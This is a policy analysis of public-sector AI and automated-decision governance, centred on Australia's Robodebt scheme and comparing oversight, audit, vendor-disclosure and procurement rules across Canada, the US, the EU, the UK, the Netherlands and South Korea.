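Australia, like the United Kingdom, has no AI statute for government, but federal agencies must follow a policy on their use of AI. Debate about that policy often refers to Robodebt, a scheme in which the federal government used automated calculations to claim debts, many of them false, from about 453,000 welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. The calculations were simple arithmetic, so the current policy would not have covered them.

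### How averaging produced false debts

Centrelink, the federal welfare service, calculates benefits each fortnight based on what a person earned in that fortnight, but the Tax Office's figures from employers often cover a whole year. *Automated decision-making*, by the lawyers Johnson and Harradine (2024), explains that the scheme raised debts by comparing averaged Tax Office figures with the wages people had reported to Centrelink.

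For example, a person might earn $26,000 in six months of full-time work, then lose the job and claim a benefit for the other six months. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that income is $1,000 a fortnight, but the person earned $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing after that. Under simplified rules, the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. The person is entitled to the full $600 while earning nothing, but earnings of $1,000 would reduce the benefit to $150. Averaging therefore produces an apparent overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 over 13 fortnights, when the person owes nothing.

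Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight, but the wrong one when earnings vary, as they often do for people who move between work and benefits.

The scheme claimed $1.7 billion in debts, according to *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian political party The Greens. At its peak in 2017 it sent out 20,000 notices a week without explaining how it had calculated the amounts. Officials had suggested it would save $1.5 billion, but the royal commission that later investigated it estimated that it cost the government a net $565 million after refunds and other expenses. Media reports linked the debts to mental illness and suicides.

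Compensation is still under way. Under a law passed in September 2026, settlement payments from a Robodebt class action do not reduce people's benefits, according to the parliamentary tracking site OPAX (*Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

### What the Royal Commission found

The royal commission on Robodebt, a public inquiry that could compel people to give evidence, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. The Department of Social Services, which is responsible for welfare policy, had received internal legal advice in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. In 2018 a law firm reached a similar conclusion in draft advice, which the department never asked it to finalise. The scheme continued until 2019, when the Federal Court found it unlawful.

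The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) therefore recommends that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on that question go to ministers with the proposal. Under the report's recommendations, a department that leaves advice in draft should record the reason within three months.

The commission also made two recommendations about automated decisions in general. The first was that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, in which people have a clear way to seek review, departments explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts can examine the business rules and algorithms. The second was that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission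 as writing that removing people from the process "was a key factor in the harm it did".

The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. It also acknowledged that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the court did. This failure is a reason to expect only modest benefits from impact assessments. The department already had advice that averaging was unlawful, so an assessment would have helped only if somebody with the power to stop the scheme had read it.

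### The national framework and the federal policy

In June 2024 the federal, state and territory governments agreed on a national framework for the assurance of AI in government. It applies Australia's eight AI ethics principles, which include fairness, privacy and contestability, to government projects. It also calls for clear governance, sound data, checks proportionate to risk, common standards and careful purchasing. Each government still writes its own rules. For example, the ACT Government's *DRAFT ACT AI Policy and Assurance Framework* gives project teams in the Australian Capital Territory a self-assessment template.

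Federal agencies follow the DTA's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), from the Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the government on technology. The first version took effect on 1 September 2024. It had only two mandatory requirements, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI*: an accountable official and a public transparency statement. The second version, in force since 15 December 2025, added duties for individual uses of AI, with these deadlines:

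| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Name an official accountable for the policy | Within 90 days of 1 September 2024 |
| Publish a transparency statement and update it every year | End of February 2025 |
| Set out a strategic position on adopting AI | 15 June 2026 |
| Give each covered use an accountable owner and enter it in an internal register | December 2026 |
| Begin impact assessments of new uses | 15 December 2026 |
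| Check existing uses and apply the policy to those it covers | 30 April 2027 |

Under the policy, agencies could therefore use AI for more than two years before they had to assess its impact. The policy does not bind the defence portfolio or the intelligence agencies, and DTA (2026) only encourages government corporations to follow it.

The policy covers a use of AI if it could cause "more than insignificant harm", materially influences administrative decisions, could significantly affect the public without human review, or is designed to use personal or classified information. The DTA can add other uses it considers risky. The policy does not cover grammar checkers or harmless early experiments. An agency with a general tool such as Microsoft Copilot may assess each use separately, or treat the whole tool as one use at the highest level of risk.

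### Who approves an impact assessment

The assessment has two stages. An official first describes the system and rates its inherent risks, those present before any safeguards. If all are low, an approving officer can end the assessment there. If any is medium or high, the team must complete eight more sections on possible harms, the people affected and the safeguards needed. The DTA tested an earlier draft with 21 agencies in late 2024.

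The DTA's *AI use case impact assessment* sets out further duties when an AI use has a high overall rating. The agency must put the use under a board or a senior executive, report it to the DTA if the agency decides to go ahead, and review it at least every 12 months.

The approving officer can also be the person accountable for the system. An official who wants to launch a fraud model could therefore confirm that its risks are low and end the assessment. The DTA asks assessors to seek peer review from colleagues "as required", but no independent reviewer has to check the rating. Canada requires a published peer review for all but its lowest level, and US agencies need a reviewer who did not help develop the system.

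Legal advice is also optional before the full assessment starts, when it might matter most. Officials who find a medium or high risk "may also consider" asking a lawyer at that stage. Given Robodebt, the DTA could reasonably make this advice compulsory for any system that reduces a payment or raises a debt.

New South Wales has been stricter about outside review. When the federal government responded to the Royal Commission in 2023, the state had a committee that reviewed custom-built AI before agencies deployed it, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

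### The audit of the Tax Office

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO), whose income data fed Robodebt, was the first agency to have its AI governance audited by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), the country's supreme audit institution, which reports to parliament. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (February 2025), the ANAO rated the ATO "partly effective" in all three areas it examined, which were governance, the development and launch of models, and monitoring.

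In May 2024 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) was using 43 AI models it had built. Its own rules required a data ethics assessment for each, but by August 74% of those in use had no completed assessment, or about 32 models if the total had not changed. The Australian National Audit Office looked more closely at 14 models launched over roughly the previous ten months and found no evidence of continuing performance monitoring for any of them. The ATO did not have a full central view of where it was using AI.

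The auditors did not test whether the models picked out the right taxpayers. The ANAO plans to keep auditing governance while it builds the skills for more technical work. The finding on ethics assessments is still a useful warning about the new federal policy. The ATO already had a rule much like the DTA's, and staff had not followed it for about three in four models because nobody was effectively checking.

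In its response, the ATO (2025) agreed to all seven of the report's recommendations, including one to complete the missing assessments, and called itself "a leading agency of data governance". If that is right, agencies with weaker data governance may have even larger gaps. Fifty-six public bodies had told the ANAO that they were using AI. The ATO was due to have an AI policy and risk guidance by December 2025 and a common system for monitoring its models by December 2026.

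### One department's transparency statement

Progress since then is well documented at the Department of Social Services, because APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* has recorded each change to the department's transparency statement since November 2025. An AI model writes the tracker's summaries, so its labels are less reliable than the department's own text.

| Update in 2026 | Main changes |
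|---|---|
| February | Named a chief AI officer and the AI tools in use; added a table of policy duties, most of them "in development" |
| July | Reported an approved AI strategy for 2026–2028; disclosed trials of Copilot and the transcription of phone calls |
| September | Disclosed software that turns scanned and handwritten applications to the National Redress Scheme into text |

The National Redress Scheme compensates people who suffered sexual abuse as children in institutions, so an error in reading an application could matter a great deal. The department states that staff check the text against the original before they make any decision. This disclosure is an improvement on 2025, when a reader would have found only a vague account of AI trials.

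The statement still has gaps. In February the department removed a promise that "efforts will be made" to protect the public from negative effects, but added a promise that a person would check every output. In September the tracker still listed the register of AI uses as a planned item. The register was not due until December, but it will be internal, so outsiders will have to rely on the statement, which describes the department's AI in general terms. Because the statement is about AI, the department could introduce another averaging rule without mentioning it there.

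### Should the rules cover simple automation?

The federal government defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Robodebt did not infer how to generate its outputs, because people wrote the rule. A computer divided income by time and applied the result to thousands of people. The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026), an opinion article, makes the same distinction between the people who chose the unlawful method and the automated data-matching that made it possible on that scale.

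Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, argues in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* that most automated government decisions use tools that are not AI, so the policy does not cover them. Her main current example is a program that calculates support packages for older people from answers an assessor enters after examining them. According to the reports Chaney relies on, neither the assessor nor a later reviewer can override the result. A reviewer can only assess the person again and re-enter the answers. If the formula undervalues a condition, the second assessment will produce the same mistake.

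One argument for separate AI rules is that a learned model may use patterns nobody can explain and can become less accurate as the population changes, whereas an expert can read a fixed formula. Rules covering all automation could also create excessive paperwork for agencies, even for systems such as the one that pays routine Medicare rebates for doctor's visits. But a readable formula protects people only if someone is allowed to read it, and Robodebt's notices did not explain the formula behind them.

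It would be better to choose which systems the rules cover by the effect of their decisions, and to require less work for low-risk systems. The DTA's test would need little rewriting. One of its criteria is that AI "will materially influence administrative decisions", and replacing "AI" with "an automated system" would have made it cover Robodebt. Canada's directive already covers systems that follow hand-written rules, but its exemption for clear legal rules would need care, because officials might have described income averaging as such a rule.

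From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty covers simple programs as well as AI, and Neely (2026) notes in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that it still applies if a person reviews the output. The duty would have required the government to disclose that Robodebt automated debt decisions, but not to test the calculation.

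How much detail agencies should publish is still in dispute. Under draft freedom of information guidance, agencies would list the decisions they automate. Commenting on the draft, the Attorney-General's Department (2026) warned that publishing algorithms could raise concerns about fraud, security and intellectual property. Agencies could still show sensitive rules to independent experts, as the Royal Commission wanted.

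### The missing law and audit body

Parliament has enacted neither the legal framework for automated decisions nor the audit body. The government consulted on the framework between November 2024 and January 2025 and received more than 40 submissions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024). One of them, *Submission to the Attorney-General Department consultation paper on ADM reform*, argued that the rules should not be limited to AI and that the government had paid too little attention to enforcement. In May 2026 the department was still developing the framework. In July, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, again listed the framework as a task for the attorney-general.

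OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts federal bills, states that an automated system needs express authority in legislation to make administrative decisions. This requirement should make officials raise legal questions earlier, but it would not have been enough to prevent Robodebt, because a law can authorise a computer to raise debts without making it lawful to base them on average income.

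The government made a weaker commitment on the audit body from the start, promising only to consider one. On 7 September 2026, Chaney introduced a bill that would create both the framework and an auditor. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require agencies to assess risks before automating significant decisions, explain the results to the people affected and let staff override high-risk systems. It would also create a public register and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, audit the systems. The bill has not passed, and a bill from an independent member has little chance without the government's support.

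The Ombudsman already publishes a guide to automated decisions, but agencies do not have to follow it. Chaney also thinks the office is short of resources. Auditing complex models would take specialists, but many automated systems need much less expertise. An auditor could have found the fault in Robodebt by taking 100 debt notices, asking for the payslips and recalculating each debt fortnight by fortnight.

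## How the national frameworks compare

Canada, the United States, the EU, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Australia differ mainly in how much they trust an organisation to check the AI system it wants to use or sell. The table compares their frameworks as of December 2026. The Netherlands has its own column because it has a register and an active public auditor in addition to the EU's rules.

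| | Canada | United States | EU | Netherlands | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Treasury Board directive | White House memorandum | Statute; high-risk rules start in December 2027 | EU AI Act and general law, plus guidance | General law, a transparency policy and voluntary guidance | Government policy |
| Systems covered | Systems that make or support decisions, including hand-written rules | High-impact AI | Listed uses, and AI in regulated products | As EU; the Court of Audit also examines simple algorithms | Tools that influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly | AI uses that meet risk criteria |
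| Who sets the risk level | Department, by questionnaire | Agency | The law's list, but providers can claim exemptions | Each organisation for now | Department, if it chooses to | Agency |
| Before launch | Impact assessment and bias tests; peer review from Level II | Tests and impact assessment | Conformity assessment; rights assessment by public deployers | Data protection assessment where the law requires it | Data protection assessment where the law requires it; equality duty | Impact assessment of covered new uses from 15 December 2026 |
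| What the public sees | Full assessment, review or summary, register | Inventory and summaries of waivers | Database, except police and migration entries | Incomplete register, audit reports | Transparency records, some with answers withheld | General statement by each agency |
| Independent check | Peer reviewers whom the department chooses | Inspectors general and GAO | Market surveillance authorities; notified bodies for some biometric systems | Court of Audit | National Audit Office; outside assurers if hired | Australian National Audit Office |
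| After a failure | Treasury Board deals with the department | Agency must stop using the system unless it has a waiver | Fines or withdrawal; member states decide how far fines apply to public bodies | Minister decides how to respond to the audit | Recommendations, or a court case under general law | Audit recommendations |

### Executive policy or statute

The Canadian, US and Australian rules are executive policies, so a new government can withdraw them without the legislature's approval. The Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's memorandum in this way, although it kept similar safeguards. An advantage of executive policies is that they can take effect sooner. Canada's rules have applied since 2020, while the EU's high-risk rules have yet to start. A bill for a broader Canadian AI statute expired when parliament was prorogued in January 2025, but Canada's existing directive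 stayed in force.

A statute is harder to repeal, but lawmakers can postpone it, as the EU did, and officials can change its effect through detailed regulations. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes how officials did the latter in South Korea, whose AI Basic Act (also called the AI Framework Act) took full effect on 22 January 2026. The science ministry did not change the Act's text but wrote rules that shifted its focus from the people an AI system affects to the system's "users", who include businesses that deploy it. Someone who loses a benefit because of an agency's model may not count as a user of that model.

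Some legal protection would remain if a government withdrew its AI policy. The courts that ruled against SyRI, South Wales Police's use of face recognition and Robodebt all applied general law, not rules written for AI. But they ruled after the systems had affected people, so withdrawing the policy would mainly remove the check before launch.

### Who decides that a system is risky

Suppose an agency buys a machine-learning model that picks out benefit claims for investigation, and an official decides each case. In Canada, the model needs an assessment because it supports a decision, and the department's answers to the assessment questions determine the risk level. A US agency would presume that the model is high-impact, but could argue that the decision is really based on the official's own review. In the EU, the supplier could argue that choosing whom to investigate is not assessing eligibility.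 An Australian official could end the assessment early by rating every inherent risk as low. A British department would not have to assign a risk level.

The EU's list leaves the least room for such arguments, but it can miss a harmful use that lawmakers did not foresee. South Korea combines a list with a way to settle doubts. The list in the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University) includes public bodies' decisions that affect the public, such as whether somebody qualifies for a service. Suppliers must check in advance whether their AI is "high-impact" and may ask the ministry to confirm. This helps careful suppliers, but those that want to avoid the label need not ask. Public buyers could close that gap by requiring the ministry's confirmation before signing a contract.

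### What outsiders can read

Canada publishes each full assessment, while US inventories and Australian transparency statements reveal much less about each system. A bare list is still useful because people can't ask for the assessment of a system they have never heard of. But it is a poor substitute for the assessment, because people who want to contest a decision need to know what the agency thought could go wrong and what it did about it.

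### The EUROSAI audit of governments' readiness

Public auditors have to choose between depth and coverage. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined the controls on nine algorithms, while the Australian National Audit Office looked at how a whole agency governs its AI. The EUROSAI parallel audit was broader still, examining whether governments were prepared for AI without auditing individual systems.

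The State Comptroller of Israel (2026) coordinated the work and announced the final report on 30 March. The other participants were the audit institutions of Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. From May 2024 to December 2025, they worked through 92 questions on strategy, budgets, regulation, infrastructure, data, security, government projects, staff and language technology. Not every institution could get an answer to every question, so the percentages in EUROSAI's report rest on between 5 and 12 responses. These are some of the results as numbers of countries:

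| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Has the government approved a dedicated AI strategy? | 6 of 12 |
| Has it published guidelines on regulating AI? | 5 of 10 |
| Must developers of public AI systems audit them for bias before deployment? | 2 of 9 |
| Are security protocols and training mandatory for staff on AI projects? | 3 of 10 |
| Does the government have ways to monitor and evaluate AI projects? | 4 of 9 |
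| Has AI clearly raised productivity? | 7 of 9 |

Every country that answered had a body responsible for AI rules, so governments have appointed overseers faster than they have given them rules to enforce. Eleven of the 12 named a shortage of skilled staff as a barrier, which may partly explain the delay in providing those rules.

The productivity result is weaker than it looks. If the same nine countries answered the last two questions, at least three reported gains without a mechanism to measure them. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Parallel audit of 12 countries on the implementation of artificial intelligence solutions* (2026) summarises the same audit much less favourably, stating that AI has not yet brought significant benefits in service quality, speed or cost. Both accounts could be true if AI saves time in particular offices but has little effect on government as a whole.

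Estonia, France, Italy, Poland, Romania and Switzerland had approved AI strategies, while Latvia, North Macedonia and Slovakia covered AI in wider digital plans. Israel ran a separate AI initiative, and Albania was still drafting its strategy. Lithuania drafted a strategy in 2019 but never adopted it.

The Lithuanian auditors' own report, which EUROSAI summarises, tells us more about assurance than the international totals do. The auditors questioned 163 public bodies and gathered more information from 22 that were carrying out AI projects. Of these 22, 18 did not identify and assess the risks of AI, and none carried out impact assessments. The bodies said the risks were relevant but that they had no method for managing them. In April 2026, the National Audit Office of Lithuania's *International audit* (2026) reported that guidance was due by 2027, but some measures, including adding AI to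 cybersecurity risk assessments, would take until 2028–2030.

### Why counts cannot rank countries

Estonia's official list contained more than 130 public-sector AI systems. When national auditors surveyed 58 large public bodies, the 48 that replied had fewer than 30 in active use in total. Officials had not updated the list for two or three years, and it included systems no longer in use. Specialists also doubted that some entries were AI. The survey did not cover every organisation on the list, which may explain part of the difference.

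The national counts are also hard to compare because they cover different things. Canada's 409 register entries include early projects, the 433 systems in the Dutch survey include some no longer in use, and the UK's roughly 130 transparency records cover only certain kinds of tool. A country could have a larger count because it uses more AI, defines it more broadly or reports it more honestly.

The share of systems with an assessment can mislead too. Suppose an agency has 100 high-impact systems and has assessed 40 of them. If it then reclassifies 50 of the other 60 as not high-impact, its assessment rate doubles from 40% to 80% (40 of 50) without any new assessments. A country with strict definitions can therefore look worse than one that lets agencies reclassify their systems freely.

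A fairer comparison would start from records that agencies keep for other reasons, such as contracts and software licences. Auditors in each country could draw 50 AI systems at random from these and check whether each has an assessment, whether the agency completed it before launch, and whether anybody has measured the system's error rate. EUROSAI's members would be well placed to try this because they have shown they can agree on common questions.

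### What vendors disclose

Agencies buy most of their AI systems from private companies, so an assessment often depends on what the vendor tells them. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this works in the United States, using the AI FactSheet, a form from the GovAI Coalition, a network of state and local governments. Vendors answer 23 open questions on the form, on topics such as a product's purpose, training data and performance.

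The researchers collected 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from government. Two researchers independently scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much they disclosed, then settled their disagreements. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that its data was "collected with proprietary methods".

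Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, though 18 of these mentioned a measure. Even a number may be of little use. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. An accuracy figure like this could be worthless for a fraud model, because if 5% of claims are fraudulent, a program that never flags a claim is right 95% of the time.

Vendors told the researchers that public records laws could reveal their methods to competitors. Some had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data that model was trained on. Many also saw the FactSheet as a chance to advertise, which is understandable because the coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry.

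The study measured how much vendors disclosed, not whether their claims were true. Vendors may also tell a buyer more in private. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation, and adding audits, pilots or tests before relying on a product. They also advise the coalition not to certify products on the basis of FactSheets alone. Mandatory documentation that only regulators can read, as under the EU's Act, would make vendors less afraid of competitors seeing what they disclose, but they would still have an interest in describing their products favourably.

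### Access through purchasing contracts

An agency can use the contract to obtain evidence that a vendor would not volunteer. Useful terms would include:

| Contract term | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The agency may test the product on its own past cases | Vendors' results may be missing or vague |
| The product logs every search or score, including the people it leaves out | Barcelona Activa could not tell whom its search platform had excluded |
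| The vendor explains which features of the data the product uses | The Dutch passport agency did not know this about its photo software |
| Public auditors get the same access as the agency | Dutch officials assumed without evidence that suppliers had proper IT controls |
| The vendor announces updates and repeats the tests | Results for one version may not apply to the next |

The right to test is probably the most valuable, because an agency can use it even when the vendor knows little about the underlying model. With 2,000 past claims and reliable records of which contained errors, the agency can measure how often the product is wrong, and for whom, without seeing the training data.

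The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for other federal agencies, has a standard clause requiring contractors to provide, on request, documentation and testing methods related to "unbiased AI principles", a term from a 2025 executive order. It also lets the government evaluate large language models for "unsolicited ideological content". Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, reports that the clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026.

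The GSA revised the clause several times. The March draft subjected contractors to unannounced government assessments, according to *AI for GSA Contractors*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block. The June draft dealt with the protection of government data in large language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*), so the standard clause may not be enough for an agency that buys a conventional fraud model.

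Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the government should test models for bias, but that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final text left less room for political misuse than earlier drafts. The clause would be more useful to someone who depends on a benefit if it gave agencies an explicit right to measure error rates.

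Demanding terms can also drive vendors away. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still sees parts of the GSA clause as an obstacle to companies that want to sell to government. A small city has little power to insist on such terms, but a vendor would find it harder to refuse hundreds of agencies that all used them. Agencies could also share test results to avoid repeating each other's work.

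### South Korea's preference for assessed products

South Korea uses public purchasing to encourage impact assessments. Under Article 35 of its AI Basic Act, companies that provide high-impact AI "shall endeavor" to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights in advance. State agencies that want to use such AI must give "priority consideration" to products that have undergone an assessment. A vendor can skip the assessment but risks losing the contract to a competitor that completed one. For a large vendor, that risk may matter more than the Act's fines, which Park puts at no more than 30 million won, or about $20,000.

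Article 35 does not specify how much priority to give assessed products, so the strength of the incentive depends on how agencies apply it. Suppose an unassessed product scores 85 out of 100 for price and quality, and an assessed one scores 82. An agency that adds five points for the assessment would choose the assessed product, while an agency that uses the assessment only to break ties would choose the unassessed one.

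A later amendment also requires public bodies to give priority consideration to AI-based products in general, The Asia Business Daily reports. An unassessed AI product could therefore gain an advantage over ordinary software that does the same job with less risk.

According to Park, the impact assessment is the only part of the Act that protects everyone a system affects, not just its users. But companies need only "endeavor" to conduct one, and a vendor's assessment may miss the risks of a particular agency's procedures. South Korea could make the preference more effective by publishing the winning product's assessment with the contract, because losing bidders would have the expertise and the motive to look for mistakes.
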